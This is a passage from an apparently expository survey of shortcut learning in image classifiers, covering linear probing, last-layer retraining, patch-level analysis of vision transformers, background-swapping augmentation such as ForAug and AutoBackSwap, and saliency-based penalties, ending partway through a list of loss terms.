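To measure decodability, researchers freeze a trained network, show it a set of images, and record the activity of one layer as a list of numbers h for each image. They then train a simple classifier, known as a linear probe, to predict a feature from those numbers. For a feature with two values, the probe gives the probability

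1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

and its training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b. Decodability is the probe's accuracy on new images. The feature can be anything the researchers have labels for, including one that the network never had to predict.

A small example shows why decodability is not evidence of use. Suppose that the last hidden layer contains two numbers, one for the background (+1 for water, −1 for land) and one for the bird (+1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird), and that the final layer calculates

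f = 3·background + 0.5·bird.

For a waterbird on land, f is −3 + 0.5 = −2.5, so the answer is "landbird". Swapping the bird never changes the answer. Yet a probe with weights of 0 and 1 identifies the bird every time, because its weights are separate from those in the network's final layer.

High decodability is weak evidence that training taught the network the feature, since a lot of information survives a pass through random layers. Probing an untrained network provides a useful baseline. Low decodability is also ambiguous, because the information may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

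### How an easy feature suppresses a hard one

Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made these comparisons in *What shapes feature representations?*, using images of a single object that varied in shape, texture and colour. They probed two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, before and after training. In the untrained networks, colour was the most decodable feature (perfectly decodable from AlexNet's last convolutional layer), followed by shape and then texture. Training a network to classify one feature made that feature more decodable, unless it was already at the maximum, and made the other two less decodable, though still above chance.

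The researchers then trained networks on data in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. One feature always ended up much more decodable than the other: colour more than shape, and shape more than texture, the same order as in the untrained networks. When colour and shape both predicted the label, shape became less decodable from some of AlexNet's layers than it had been before training. Standard training can therefore remove information about a feature that predicts every label. The order is further evidence that texture is not always easier for these networks than shape.

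Suppression in these images was only partial, but in a second experiment the network came closer to never learning a feature. Each input was a string of 32 bits. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature from the first 16 bits, while the hard feature required an exclusive-or of the other 16, which is nonlinear. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. Hermann and Lampinen varied how often the easy feature matched it and trained a five-layer network on 256 examples.

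The network relied more on the easy feature than on the hard one, even when the easy feature was right only 80% of the time. A probe could decode the easy feature fairly well even when it was useless for the task, but could reliably decode the hard feature only from networks that were using it. Nonlinear probes did little better. Single bits from the hard half of the input could still be decoded with about 80% accuracy, so the network kept some of the information needed to compute the hard feature without computing it. An image classifier could similarly retain a bird's edges and colours without combining them into a feature that identifies the bird. However, results from a small network with 256 training examples are weak evidence about how often this happens.

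### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, turned the probe into a repair. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a network in the standard way on the full training set.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others. A ResNet-50 then turns each image into 2,048 numbers.
3. Train a new last layer on a small set of images in which every combination of label and background is equally common.

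For Waterbirds, the balanced set had only about 500 images, far fewer than the number of features. The researchers therefore added a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, λ·Σ|wⱼ|, which sets many weights to exactly zero. They also averaged ten last layers, each trained on a different balanced sample.

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, or to 87.7% without the penalty. A method that gives more weight to whichever group is doing worst, and needs the background label of every training image, reached 91.4%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, but this average weights each group by its share of the training set, where the background is a useful cue.

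In another test, Kirichenko and colleagues removed the background instead of changing the last layer. They trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds and tested them on the usual images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Training images | Usual test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
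| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

All four networks could classify the birds about equally well once the background was removed. The researchers found that this was because a network's score for an image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, as in the two-number example above. Making the background grey removes its misleading score and leaves the bird's.

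The last row suggests that a network can have low worst-group accuracy without relying on a learned link between scenery and label. The network trained only on grey backgrounds could not have learned such a link from the Waterbirds images, but it did about as badly on the usual test images as the network trained on the 95% version, probably because the scenery was unfamiliar.

### Where the bird features came from

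These results show that the networks represented the birds, but they may have learned to do so from ImageNet rather than Waterbirds, since every network in the table above started from one pretrained on ImageNet. To test the effect of pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues changed how the layers beneath the last one were trained and repeated the comparison on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair. The figures are worst-group accuracy before and after retraining the last layer.

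| Training of the lower layers | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset | 74.9% → 92.9% | 46.9% → 88.3% |
| ImageNet, then the dataset without its rarest groups | 31.9% → 89.9% | 21.7% → 89.0% |
| The dataset only | 6.9% → 53.9% | 39.8% → 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% after | 73.1% after |

On Waterbirds, a network trained only on ImageNet reached 88.7% with a new last layer, while one trained only on Waterbirds reached 53.9%. Most of the usable information about the birds could therefore have come from ImageNet. Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training images, which may be too few to learn to recognise birds from scratch. CelebA is much better evidence that standard training learns the core feature while relying on a shortcut. There, a new last layer raised a network without pretraining from 39.8% to 85.0%, well above what ImageNet features alone could support.

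The second row shows that the lower layers do not always have to be trained on images that break the correlation. In that row, only the new last layer was trained on such images, and the result was nearly as good on Waterbirds and slightly better on CelebA.

Pretraining may also explain a result that is hard to reconcile with the argument from simplicity. Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the Waterbirds task, so that the network had to classify the background and the bird was the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% when the bird matched the background 95% of the time and 36.1% when it always matched, close to the 73.8% and 38.4% for the original task. If networks favoured backgrounds because they are simpler, accuracy on the reversed task should have been much higher. A pretrained ResNet-50 apparently uses the bird as a shortcut about as readily as the background. ImageNet has many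 classes of bird, so pretraining may have made birds unusually easy to use. The result fits Marty and colleagues' suggestion that a pretrained network already contains much of a complex feature's description.

### When the harder feature is missing

The clearest evidence of what standard training learns by itself comes from networks without pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small ResNet from random weights on images that joined a simple digit, 0 or 1, to a harder picture. The harder picture was another digit, an item of clothing or, in MNIST-CIFAR, a photograph of a car or truck. The harder picture always matched the label, while the simple digit matched it 95%, 99% or 100% of the time.

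When the simple digit was always right during training, worst-group accuracy was 0% because the networks followed the digit in every conflict. A probe could still partly decode the harder picture. To test whether the networks had learned this information, the researchers probed other networks trained only on the simple digits. These controls had never needed the harder picture, but a probe still decoded it with a worst-group accuracy of 92.5% for the second digit, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for photographs.

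Only the second digit was clearly more decodable, at 99%, from the networks trained on both halves than from the controls. For clothing and photographs, the results were comparable to the controls. So there is no good evidence that a network trained on MNIST-CIFAR learns anything about the photograph when the digit perfectly predicts the label, and this looks like a true failure to learn. This agrees with the original finding of Shah and colleagues, who tested only perfect correlations.

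When 1% of the training images were exceptions, however, the harder picture became almost as decodable in all three versions as it was for a network trained on that picture alone. A small number of exceptions can thus be enough for a network to learn the harder feature, even if it still gives the easy one too much weight. Du's images were an intermediate case. The digit narrowed the choice of label but did not determine it, and a new last layer recovered only part of the accuracy that the photographs allowed.

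Texture and shape seem to be another intermediate case. Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and retrained its last layer on Stylized-ImageNet, where texture is uninformative. Shape bias on cue-conflict images rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% when the whole network was trained on the stylised images. The last layer therefore accounts for some of the preference for texture, but the features beneath it account for more. Retraining the last layer also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%, a large drop for a modest gain in shape bias.

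### The need for images that break the correlation

Retraining the last layer works because the background does not help predict the label in the new training images. If every available waterbird is on water, the water is as useful a cue for the new last layer as it was for the old one.

A small number of balanced images can be enough because they only have to reweight features the network has already learned. When Kirichenko and colleagues used the same images to train every layer from random weights, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 35.6%, so the images were not enough to teach the features themselves. Someone still has to know which background is misleading and find or label examples without it. Kirichenko and colleagues describe later work by Qiu and colleagues that avoids the labels by holding back some training images at random and giving more weight to those with a high loss.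 This method presumably still needs the held-back images to include some without the misleading background.

Follow-up work by Izmailov and colleagues (2022) also supports the claim about features. They compared networks by retraining the last layer of each. On several datasets, features from standard training were highly competitive with those from methods designed to avoid shortcuts. Much of the benefit of those methods may therefore come from changing the weights in the last layer.

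In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined last-layer retraining on medical data and investigated why it works. They conclude that it can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations. This is plausible even with perfectly balanced images, because if one of the 2,048 numbers responds to both the bird and the water, the new layer cannot use its information about the bird without also using some about the water.

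### Patches that favour the object

A probe finds information by training a new classifier. In a vision transformer, researchers can also apply the network's existing classifier to separate parts of an image. Bersch and colleagues did this for ViT-B/16, using 75,000 of the pasted images in ImageNet-OOC1k. ViT-B/16 divides an image into 196 patches and adds a summary token, an extra position that collects information from the patches and from which the network predicts the image's class. Applying the existing classifier to a patch at any layer gives a predicted class for that patch.

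The network labelled 57.2% of the images correctly. The researchers called an error "found but lost" if at least 20 patches predicted the object's exact class after the last layer, and "no detection" if fewer did. Of the correct answers, 98.9% also had at least 20 such patches.

| | Found but lost | No detection |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all images | 14.1% | 28.7% |
| Average number of patches predicting the object | 54 | 3.5 |
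| Right class among the network's top five | 98.7% | 37% |
| Median rank of the right class | 2 | 9 |

When the network was right and the patches strongly favoured the object, an average of 142 patches predicted its class. The objects covered only about a tenth of the image, roughly 20 patches, which means that many of the patches predicting the class showed only background. Patches in a transformer exchange information, and evidence for the object normally spreads across the image from layer to layer. In the found-but-lost errors, it spread only part of the way. The summary token moved towards the object's class along with the patches until the last layer. There it moved away, while the patches' support for the object kept growing.

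In about a third of this network's errors, therefore, evidence for the object was present but the network gave a different answer. The proportion was lower in the other four transformers the team tested, ranging from just under a third to about a tenth in the smallest. No-detection errors also accounted for most of the drop in accuracy as backgrounds became less suitable, while found-but-lost errors changed less in frequency. Unsuitable backgrounds therefore lowered accuracy mainly by leaving little evidence for the object in the patches.

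A no-detection error does not necessarily mean that the object is absent from the network's activity. The final classifier was trained on the summary token rather than the patches, so a probe trained on the patches might detect more. In more than a third of these errors, the right class was among the top five.

### Recovering the lost answers

Bersch and colleagues then tested whether they could correct the found-but-lost errors without retraining anything. The right class was often the network's second choice, and the patches supporting it tended to form a compact cluster, as an object would, while those supporting the wrong answer were more scattered. The researchers measured the spread of a class as the average distance of its patches from their common centre, using the layer before the last. Their rule swaps the first and second choices if all of these conditions hold:

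- The spread of the second choice is smaller by more than one patch width.
- The two classes' final scores differ by less than 1.
- The classes are sufficiently dissimilar, with a distance above 0.5 on the benchmark's scale from 0 to 1. This avoids swaps between near neighbours such as two similar birds.

The rule corrected 4,277 found-but-lost errors, about 40% of the total, and 428 other errors, but it also made 456 correct answers wrong. The net gain was 4,249 images out of 75,000, or 5.7 percentage points. In the found-but-lost cases that the rule corrected, the network's activity therefore contained enough information to choose the right class.

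However, the researchers chose the thresholds using the same images. When they applied the rule unchanged to the four other transformers, accuracy rose by only 0.9 to 1.9 points. In the smallest transformer, the rule made more correct answers wrong than it fixed found-but-lost errors, and accuracy rose only because it also fixed other mistakes. These results suggest that the large gain was partly specific to ViT-B/16.

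The rule also does not explain why the evidence was lost. One of the four transformers averages its patches instead of using a summary token, yet 14.9% of its answers were found-but-lost errors, so the problem also occurs without summary tokens. With averaging, a compact group of patches that favour the object can be outweighed by a larger number that favour something else.

### Making a network use the photograph

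A 2026 doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, returns to MNIST-CIFAR and obtains networks that respond to the photograph. This does not contradict Shah and colleagues' result, because the networks were not trained in the standard way.

The method starts from the fact that any table of weights W is a sum of simple components,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

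in order of decreasing strength σ. Each component responds to one pattern v in the layer's input and produces one pattern u in its output. The thesis assumes that the strongest components contain the features that matter most to the network. After training a four-layer network normally, it records the three strongest input patterns in each layer. A new network then trains from scratch on the same data, with every update restricted so that its weights cannot respond to those patterns. The list of blocked patterns grows with each round.

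The first network behaved as Shah and colleagues had found. Replacing the digit with one from the other class gave an error of nearly 100%, and replacing the photograph made no difference. The two strongest patterns in its first layer were digit detectors. Over the following rounds, the networks relied on increasingly fine details of the digits, and eventually on the photographs. In late rounds, replacing the photograph with one from the other class gave an error above 70%, so the photograph now determined most answers.

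The experiment confirms the original result for standard training and also shows that the same kind of network can use the photograph once the patterns it normally relies on are blocked. Shah and colleagues had already shown that networks learn complex features when the simple one is removed from the data. This experiment restricts the weights instead and leaves the data unchanged, which is more useful because nobody has to identify the simple feature in advance.

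The thesis also probed the middle layers for the difference between cars and trucks. Accuracy was 65.1% for five early networks combined and 69.3%, with an uncertainty of 3.9 points, for five late ones. The 65.1% is weak evidence that the early networks represented the photograph without using it. The thesis acknowledges that the probe was large enough to learn much of the distinction itself, and there was no untrained network for comparison. The digit-only control of Kirichenko and colleagues reached 61.4% on a similar task, so the early networks may have learned little or nothing about the photographs.

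Blocking patterns did not work as well in larger image classifiers. The thesis combined the features of several networks and tested them on a new set of photographs. Accuracy was 30.4% when each network had been blocked from using earlier networks' patterns and 29.8% when the networks differed only in their random starting weights. A larger network can probably relearn the same feature along a slightly different direction, so the restriction may change its weights without changing what it detects.

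## Training on images with new backgrounds

Retraining the last layer stops a network from relying on the background only if some images break the link between background and label, and such images may be rare or missing. Researchers can create them by background swapping, which means cutting objects out of the training photographs and pasting them onto other scenes while keeping each object's label.

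### How swapping changes the loss

In the Waterbirds training set, a rule that uses only the background can lower the average loss to about 0.17. If researchers instead paste each bird onto a background chosen without regard to the bird's type, water appears equally often behind waterbirds and landbirds. The best rule that ignores the bird then gives every image a 77% chance of showing a landbird, because 77% of the birds are landbirds, and its average loss is 0.54. To reduce the loss further, the network has to use the bird or memorise individual images, and memorising is harder if each bird gets a new background on every pass through the data.

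Swapping backgrounds therefore targets the first step of the argument from simplicity. The background is still simple and covers most of the image, but it no longer predicts the label.

Most versions of the method follow the same steps:

1. Mark the pixels that belong to the object, either by hand or with a segmentation network, which outlines objects automatically.
2. Cut out the object and fill the hole, for example with copies of nearby scenery or with the output of an inpainting network, which generates a plausible continuation of the surroundings.
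3. Choose one of the filled backgrounds for each object.
4. Paste the object onto it, often after moving or resizing the object.
5. Train the classifier on the new images.

### Random, matching and always-wrong backgrounds

Xiao and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the background. They trained a ResNet-50 on each version of their nine-class dataset, ImageNet-9, and tested it on the others. The last column shows accuracy on scenes without the object, where random guessing gives 11%.

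| Training images | Ordinary photographs | Random backgrounds | Fixed wrong backgrounds | Scenes alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 86.0% | 53.6% | 48.8% | 40.5% |
| Objects on backgrounds from the same class | 75.0% | 51.4% | 45.4% | 41.6% |
| Objects on backgrounds from random classes | 73.2% | 71.5% | 71.1% | 14.6% |
| Objects on backgrounds from one fixed wrong class | 52.3% | 53.3% | 78.1% | 8.2% |
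| Objects on black | 54.6% | 35.9% | 33.0% | 22.6% |

Xiao and colleagues found that training on images with random backgrounds raised accuracy on such images by about 18 points, though they also give the gain as 17.3 points. Familiarity with pasted images cannot explain this, because training on objects pasted onto matching backgrounds brought no gain. The network trained on random backgrounds also became almost unable to classify images that showed only a background.

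Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 12.7 points. Most of this loss seems to come from the cutting and pasting, and perhaps from inaccurate masks, rather than from the loss of useful context. The network trained on matching backgrounds lost 10.9 points even though its backgrounds still predicted the label.

The last two rows show why the training images need backgrounds that are unrelated to the label. When every class had its own wrong background, the network learned to associate each class with its new background and did no better on random backgrounds than after standard training. The network trained on black backgrounds could not rely on scenery, but it also got no practice at recognising objects surrounded by it.

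### Adding images without the object

Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, kept the original photographs and added two altered copies of each. A factual image keeps the object and changes the background, so the label stays the same. A counterfactual image keeps the background and removes the object, so the label should no longer apply. If p(y | x) is the probability that the network gives to label y for image x, the loss is

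−log p(y | original) − log p(y | factual) − log(1 − p(y | counterfactual)).

The last term penalises a network that still predicts "waterbird" when the image no longer contains the bird. The penalty is 3.0 if the network gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.95, and 0.69 if the probability is 0.5.

With only two classes, lowering the probability of "waterbird" raises the probability of "landbird", so this term also makes an empty lake a training example of a landbird. Each background then appears once with its usual label and once with the opposite one, so the background alone no longer predicts the label. But a network that detects whether a bird is present could still associate water with "waterbird" when there is a bird and with "landbird" when there isn't.

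Chang and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds with a pretrained ResNet-50:

| Training images | Matching backgrounds | Mismatched backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 98.4% | 76.1% |
| With factual images (noise as background) | 98.4% | 80.7% |
| With counterfactual images (inpainted) | 95.2% | 85.6% |
| With both | 94.8% | 89.6% |

Training on both kinds of image gave the best result on mismatched backgrounds, so the two kinds helped in different ways. Only the counterfactual images reduced accuracy on matching backgrounds.

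On ImageNet-9, training with factual images with shuffled background pixels raised accuracy from 51.5% to 57.1% on random backgrounds and from 82.0% to 83.5% on ordinary photographs. Xiao and colleagues' networks, trained only on pasted images, had lost accuracy on ordinary photographs. The benefit was less clear on photographs from wildlife cameras at new locations, where the best combination of factual and counterfactual images improved a measure of ranking quality from 70.2 to 72.3. Results varied by one to two points between runs.

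### Recombining all of ImageNet

In *ForAug*, Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025) applied background swapping to the full ImageNet training set. They prepared the objects and backgrounds once, before training. A segmentation network took the class name and a broader category (for example, "sorrel, a type of horse") and produced up to three masks per photograph. An inpainting network then removed the masked object.

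Six existing classifiers help to choose the best mask. Let F be the average probability that they give to the correct class when they see only the cut-out object on grey, and B the same average for the filled background. If r is the size of the object relative to the background, the score is

log F + log(1 − B) + 2·log(1 − |r − 0.1|).

The first two terms favour a mask that contains enough of the object to recognise it and leaves no sign of it outside the mask. The third discourages very large masks. The team also discards any background in which at least 80% of the pixels are inpainted, which removes about a tenth of the backgrounds.

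On each pass through the training data, the program places every object at a random position on a random background from any class. The object's new size depends on how much of its original picture it filled and how much the background's former object filled, with a random variation of up to 30%. The program blurs the object's edge slightly, then applies the usual crops and colour changes. Each pass also includes some unaltered images, and their share rises as training continues.

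The accuracy gains on ordinary ImageNet photographs depended on the network and on how much the standard training already altered its images:

| Network | Other alterations | Without ForAug | With ForAug |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, a medium-sized transformer | Light | 69.5% | 75.5% |
| ViT-B | Moderate | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| ViT-B | Strong | 81.9% | 81.9% |
| ViT-L, a larger transformer | Strong | 79.3% | 82.4% |
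| ResNet-50 | Moderate | 78.3% | 78.8% |

These gains are not good evidence that the networks had been neglecting the objects. With a smaller transformer, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.7% when each new background came from the object's own class, and to 81.4% when it came from any class. Backgrounds from the same class still predict the label, so about two thirds of the larger gain must have come from something other than breaking the link between background and label, such as more varied scenes, positions and sizes.

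A separate test better isolates ForAug's effect on how much models rely on backgrounds. Nauen and colleagues pasted small objects onto either their original backgrounds or random ones. For a small transformer trained with strong image alterations, ForAug made no difference to accuracy on ordinary photographs, but it reduced the accuracy gap between original and random backgrounds from 25.7 points to 20.5. For ResNet-50, the gap shrank only from 21.4 points to 20.0.

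Ryali, Schwab and Morcos (2021) had also found little benefit for ResNet-50. In *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*, new backgrounds did not improve its ImageNet accuracy when it trained on labels, but raised it by one to two points when it learned without labels by matching altered copies of the same photograph. Both copies normally show the same background, so a network can match them without using the object. Giving each copy a different background makes this harder.

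### Measuring foreground focus

Nauen and colleagues also used saliency maps to estimate how much the networks used the object. Their measure, foreground focus, is

(share of importance on the object) / (share of the image that the object covers).

If an object covers 20% of an image and receives 50% of the total importance, its foreground focus is 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. If importance is spread evenly over the image, the ratio is 1. The highest possible value is 5 for an object that covers 20% of the image and 1.25 for one that covers 80%. Because this limit depends on the object's size, comparisons between networks are fair only on the same images.

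Training with ForAug increased foreground focus in almost all the networks, as measured with three kinds of saliency map. This agrees with the smaller gap on random backgrounds, but saliency maps are weaker evidence of what a network relies on.

### Swapping with a few hundred labelled images

Large segmentation networks may work poorly on specialised images, such as those from industry or science. AutoBackSwap, the method of Roder and Schweighofer, trains a small detector for each dataset instead. For Waterbirds, one person divided each of 287 images, about 6% of the training set, into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and marked the patches that contained part of the bird. This took a little over four hours. The detector then found the birds in the remaining images.

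The method uses two masks for each image. A tight mask cuts out the bird with as little background as possible. A looser mask removes the bird and a margin around it from the background, because an inpainting network might extend a leftover wing or tail into a new bird. After filling the hole, the program rotates, resizes and moves the cut-out bird and pastes it onto another background.

The program chooses each new background without using scene labels. It picks one of the two bird classes with equal probability, then takes a background from that class's images. In the full training set, 95% of waterbird images and 5% of landbird images show water, so any bird has about a 50% chance of appearing on water. Choosing uniformly from all the backgrounds would put only about 26% of the birds on water, but the proportion would still be the same for both classes. Switching between these two rules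 changed worst-group accuracy by no more than about half a percentage point.

### The trained methods on Waterbirds

Roder and Schweighofer compared AutoBackSwap with seven other training methods, on the full dataset and on a version without the 240 birds with mismatched backgrounds. The table shows worst-group accuracy for pretrained networks, averaged over five runs.

| Method | ResNet-50, with exceptions | ResNet-50, without | Transformer, with exceptions | Transformer, without |
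|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 33.4% | 63.1% | 21.4% |
| Blending images and changing colours | 74.3% | 15.9% | 66.0% | 19.4% |
| More weight on the worst group | 82.2% | 27.6% | 80.7% | 20.4% |
| Matching feature statistics across backgrounds | 78.4% | 22.0% | 64.1% | 20.8% |
| Last layer retrained, more weight on errors | 78.6% | 22.2% | 59.9% | 19.9% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | 90.7% | 15.1% | 87.7% | 20.9% |
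| Factual and counterfactual images | 85.7% | 79.1% | 78.5% | 45.5% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.8% |

Without the exceptions, only the two methods that create new combinations of bird and background improved on standard training. The others reweight or modify existing images, and none of those images break the correlation. Last-layer retraining had the largest fall, from 90.7% to 15.1%. The images used for retraining caused this fall, since the method still works when the lower layers are trained without the exceptions, as long as the new last layer is trained on a balanced set.

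AutoBackSwap lost less than one point and beat the next best method by 13.1 points with ResNet-50. This is strong evidence that swapping backgrounds can make up for missing exceptions on this dataset. It does not show that swapping taught the networks to recognise birds, because the pretrained networks of Kirichenko and colleagues could already recognise them once the misleading background was removed.

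AutoBackSwap's lead over training on factual and counterfactual images may depend partly on the settings. Roder and Schweighofer tuned every method with ResNet-50 on the full dataset and kept those settings when training without the exceptions. They adapted the settings to the transformer by a general rule, which may have suited the factual and counterfactual method less well because it has three loss terms. On the other hand, they gave that method exact outlines of every bird, while AutoBackSwap had only its detector.

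The advantage was also smaller on other datasets. Among the trained methods, AutoBackSwap had the highest worst-group accuracy on four of six versions of Spawrious, the generated pictures of dogs, and the factual and counterfactual method had the highest on the other two. On one version, AutoBackSwap scored 88.9% and standard training scored 89.1%. On generated pictures of vehicles, standard training scored 9.5%, AutoBackSwap 87.2%, and the factual and counterfactual method 87.5%.

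### When the masks are wrong

A mask that cuts off part of the object is much worse than one that includes too much scenery. When Roder and Schweighofer trained detectors on labels that marked a patch as bird if even one of its pixels belonged to a bird, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly. It fell sharply when the labels marked only patches that the bird filled completely. Nauen and colleagues saw the same pattern when they enlarged or shrank their masks.

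A little extra scenery around a bird apparently gives the network only a weak cue. A mask that is too small cuts off parts of the bird and can leave them in the background, which may then be placed behind a bird of the other class. Coarse grids caused similar problems. AutoBackSwap's worst-group accuracy was much lower with grids of 8 by 8 patches or fewer, and labelling more images did not make up the difference.

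Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, calculates how many damaged objects a simple model can tolerate. Its inputs are a core feature, which matches the label with probability p, and several independent shortcuts. Edits make some shortcuts uninformative, but a fraction δ of the edited images also have the core feature reversed while keeping the old label. If one shortcut remains, with predictivity ρ, a linear model trained with log-loss on unlimited data classifies every combination of shortcuts correctly, when the core feature is intact, only if

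δ < (p − ρ) / (2p − 1).

If p is 0.99 and ρ is 0.95, the limit is 0.04 / 0.98, or about 4% of the images. If the edits cover every shortcut, 0.5 replaces ρ and the limit rises to 50%. Errors in the masks therefore matter most when another shortcut is available. In Alavi's simulations, the actual limit was always within one percentage point of the predicted one. Errors in real masks usually damage an object without turning it into the opposite class, so the formula probably sets the limit too low for them.

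### Traces of the editing

Cutting and pasting leaves traces, such as sharp edges and smooth inpainted areas. These become a shortcut only if they help predict the label. Ordinary background swapping should not make them predictive, because images of every class are edited the same way.

Counterfactual images are more vulnerable, because the filled hole appears only in images where the original label is wrong. A network can reduce the loss by detecting the filling, without changing how it uses the scenery. This may explain why some fillings lowered accuracy in experiments by Chang and colleagues. On Waterbirds, counterfactual images filled with noise lowered accuracy on mismatched backgrounds from 76.1% to 73.2%, while inpainted ones raised it to 85.6%. On ImageNet-9, filling the hole with tiles of nearby scenery lowered accuracy on random backgrounds from 51.5% to 46.5%. However, plain grey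 filling helped on Waterbirds, so the pattern is not entirely consistent.

Xiao and colleagues avoided inpainting because a network might learn to fill a gap in a flower with an insect, which would put the missing object back. For AutoBackSwap, however, the type of filling made little difference, as inpainting gave a worst-group accuracy about two points higher than simpler fillings such as scrambled pixels or the image's average colour.

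Removing the original object from a background matters far more than the look of the hole it leaves. Nauen and colleagues started from plain copy-and-paste, which puts an object on top of another intact photograph, and added the parts of ForAug one at a time. Accuracy was 43.0% after they introduced varied sizes, and rose to 68.7% when they replaced the intact photographs with backgrounds in which the original object had been removed and the hole filled in. An intact photograph usually adds a second object from the wrong class, which makes the label ambiguous.

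That 68.7% accuracy is still well below the 79.1% reached by training without pasting. Adding the unaltered photographs to the training set raised accuracy to 81.2%. Even traces of pasting that do not predict the label can therefore reduce accuracy, because a network trained only on edited images does not learn to classify unedited ones as well.

### When the context was useful

A network that learns to ignore every background will do so even when the object is blurred or partly hidden and the background could help identify it. Ying and colleagues measured this trade-off. The balanced Waterbirds test cannot detect it, but Chang and colleagues found it using a separate test on matching backgrounds.

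Keeping some original photographs is a compromise that leaves the network with a weaker reason to use the background. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and the background predicts the label 95% of the time in the originals and 50% of the time in the swapped images. If half of the training images are originals, the background predicts the label 72.5% of the time overall. ForAug also keeps some originals, which may be why it improved accuracy on ordinary photographs while only partly closing the gap on random backgrounds. The best share of originals depends on how often objects will appear in unusual places after training, which cannot be determined from the training images.

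### Shortcuts that a swap leaves in place

Anything inside the mask moves with the object, so a cat's fur is just as predictive on a new background, and a network that relies on it can keep doing so. Roder and Schweighofer warn that their method does not address such features. Masks can also include more than the labelled object. Nauen and colleagues found that masks for the busby, a tall fur military hat, often cover a larger object, presumably the wearer. A uniform that predicts the hat would then be carried over to the new background with it.

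Chang and colleagues suggest extending their method to shortcuts on the object itself. If blue objects mostly belong to one class, factual images could show the objects in random colours, and counterfactual images could show blue without the object's shape. Stylized-ImageNet does something similar for texture. But someone has to know which feature is the shortcut, whereas swapping backgrounds only requires knowing where the object is.

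Replacing the background can leave a second shortcut outside the object. Each image in UrbanCars, a dataset described in *Inference Dynamics* (2026), shows a car against a background with another object, which matches the car's class 95% of the time. Replacing everything outside the car would remove both cues, but replacing only the background would leave the other object in place.

Alavi shows that fixing one shortcut can then make some errors more common. In the same linear model, each feature adds or subtracts the logarithm of its odds of being right. Suppose that the car is right 90% of the time, which contributes 2.20, and that the scenery and the other object are each right 95% of the time, which contributes 2.94. For an image with a misleading object but the usual scenery, the total is

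2.20 + 2.94 − 2.94 = 2.20,

so the answer is correct. If swapping makes the scenery uninformative, the total becomes 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74, and the answer is wrong. The scenery had been cancelling out the other object. Images in which both cues mislead still improve, from about −3.7 to −0.7, though not enough to change the answer. If the car were right 99% of the time, it would contribute 4.60, and removing the scenery alone would be enough to get every combination right.

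Alavi's training procedure looks for further shortcuts by editing images and measuring how much the network's output changes. With edits from an image generator, it outperformed standard training on five of six benchmarks but did worse than with exact edits.

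## Training the network where to look

Background swapping changes the training images to break the link between background and label. Other methods leave that link in place. Some penalize the network when its prediction depends on pixels outside the object, while others crop or mask the image so that those pixels never reach the classifier. The penalty relies on an estimate of which pixels the network uses, and that estimate can be wrong.

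### Saliency maps and attention maps

Researchers calculate saliency maps, the estimates of each pixel's contribution to an answer, in several ways:

- The input gradient is the rate at which the output changes as the pixel changes.
- Integrated gradients average that rate along a straight path from a black image to the real one, then multiply it by the pixel's value.
- Occlusion blanks out one part of the image at a time and records the change in the output.
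- Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, where each channel is a coarse grid of activity. It weights each channel by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel, adds up the grids, and sets negative values to zero.

In a transformer, an "attention map" is the set of weights that determine how much each patch draws on the others. Many papers also use the term for a Grad-CAM map, even when the network has no attention layers.

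Neither kind of map directly shows what the network uses. An input gradient describes only tiny changes to one image. In the earlier example, the final layer calculates f = 3·background + 0.5·bird, so the network uses the background in the same way for a waterbird on water and a waterbird on land. Yet the gradient of the probability with respect to the background is 0.09 for the first and 0.21 for the second. Occlusion makes larger changes but leaves an unfamiliar hole in the image.

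Grad-CAM maps and attention weights have a different problem. By the last layers, activity at one position can depend on the whole image, so its location doesn't show where the information came from. In the transformer that Bersch and colleagues examined, many patches covering only background predicted the object's class.

### Penalising evidence outside the object

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a penalty on input gradients to the ordinary loss. Someone first marks the pixels that should not affect the answer. If A is 1 for a marked pixel and 0 for any other, the loss is

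Σ −y_nk·log ŷ_nk + λ₁·Σ (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂·Σ θᵢ²,

where n runs over images, k over classes and d over pixels. The terms have these roles:

- −y_nk·log ŷ_nk is the usual cross-entropy. The label y_nk is 1 for the correct class, and ŷ_nk is the probability that the network gives to class k.
- The term with λ₁ grows when a small change to a marked pixel would change the log-probabilities.
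- The term with λ₂ is weight decay on the parameters θ.

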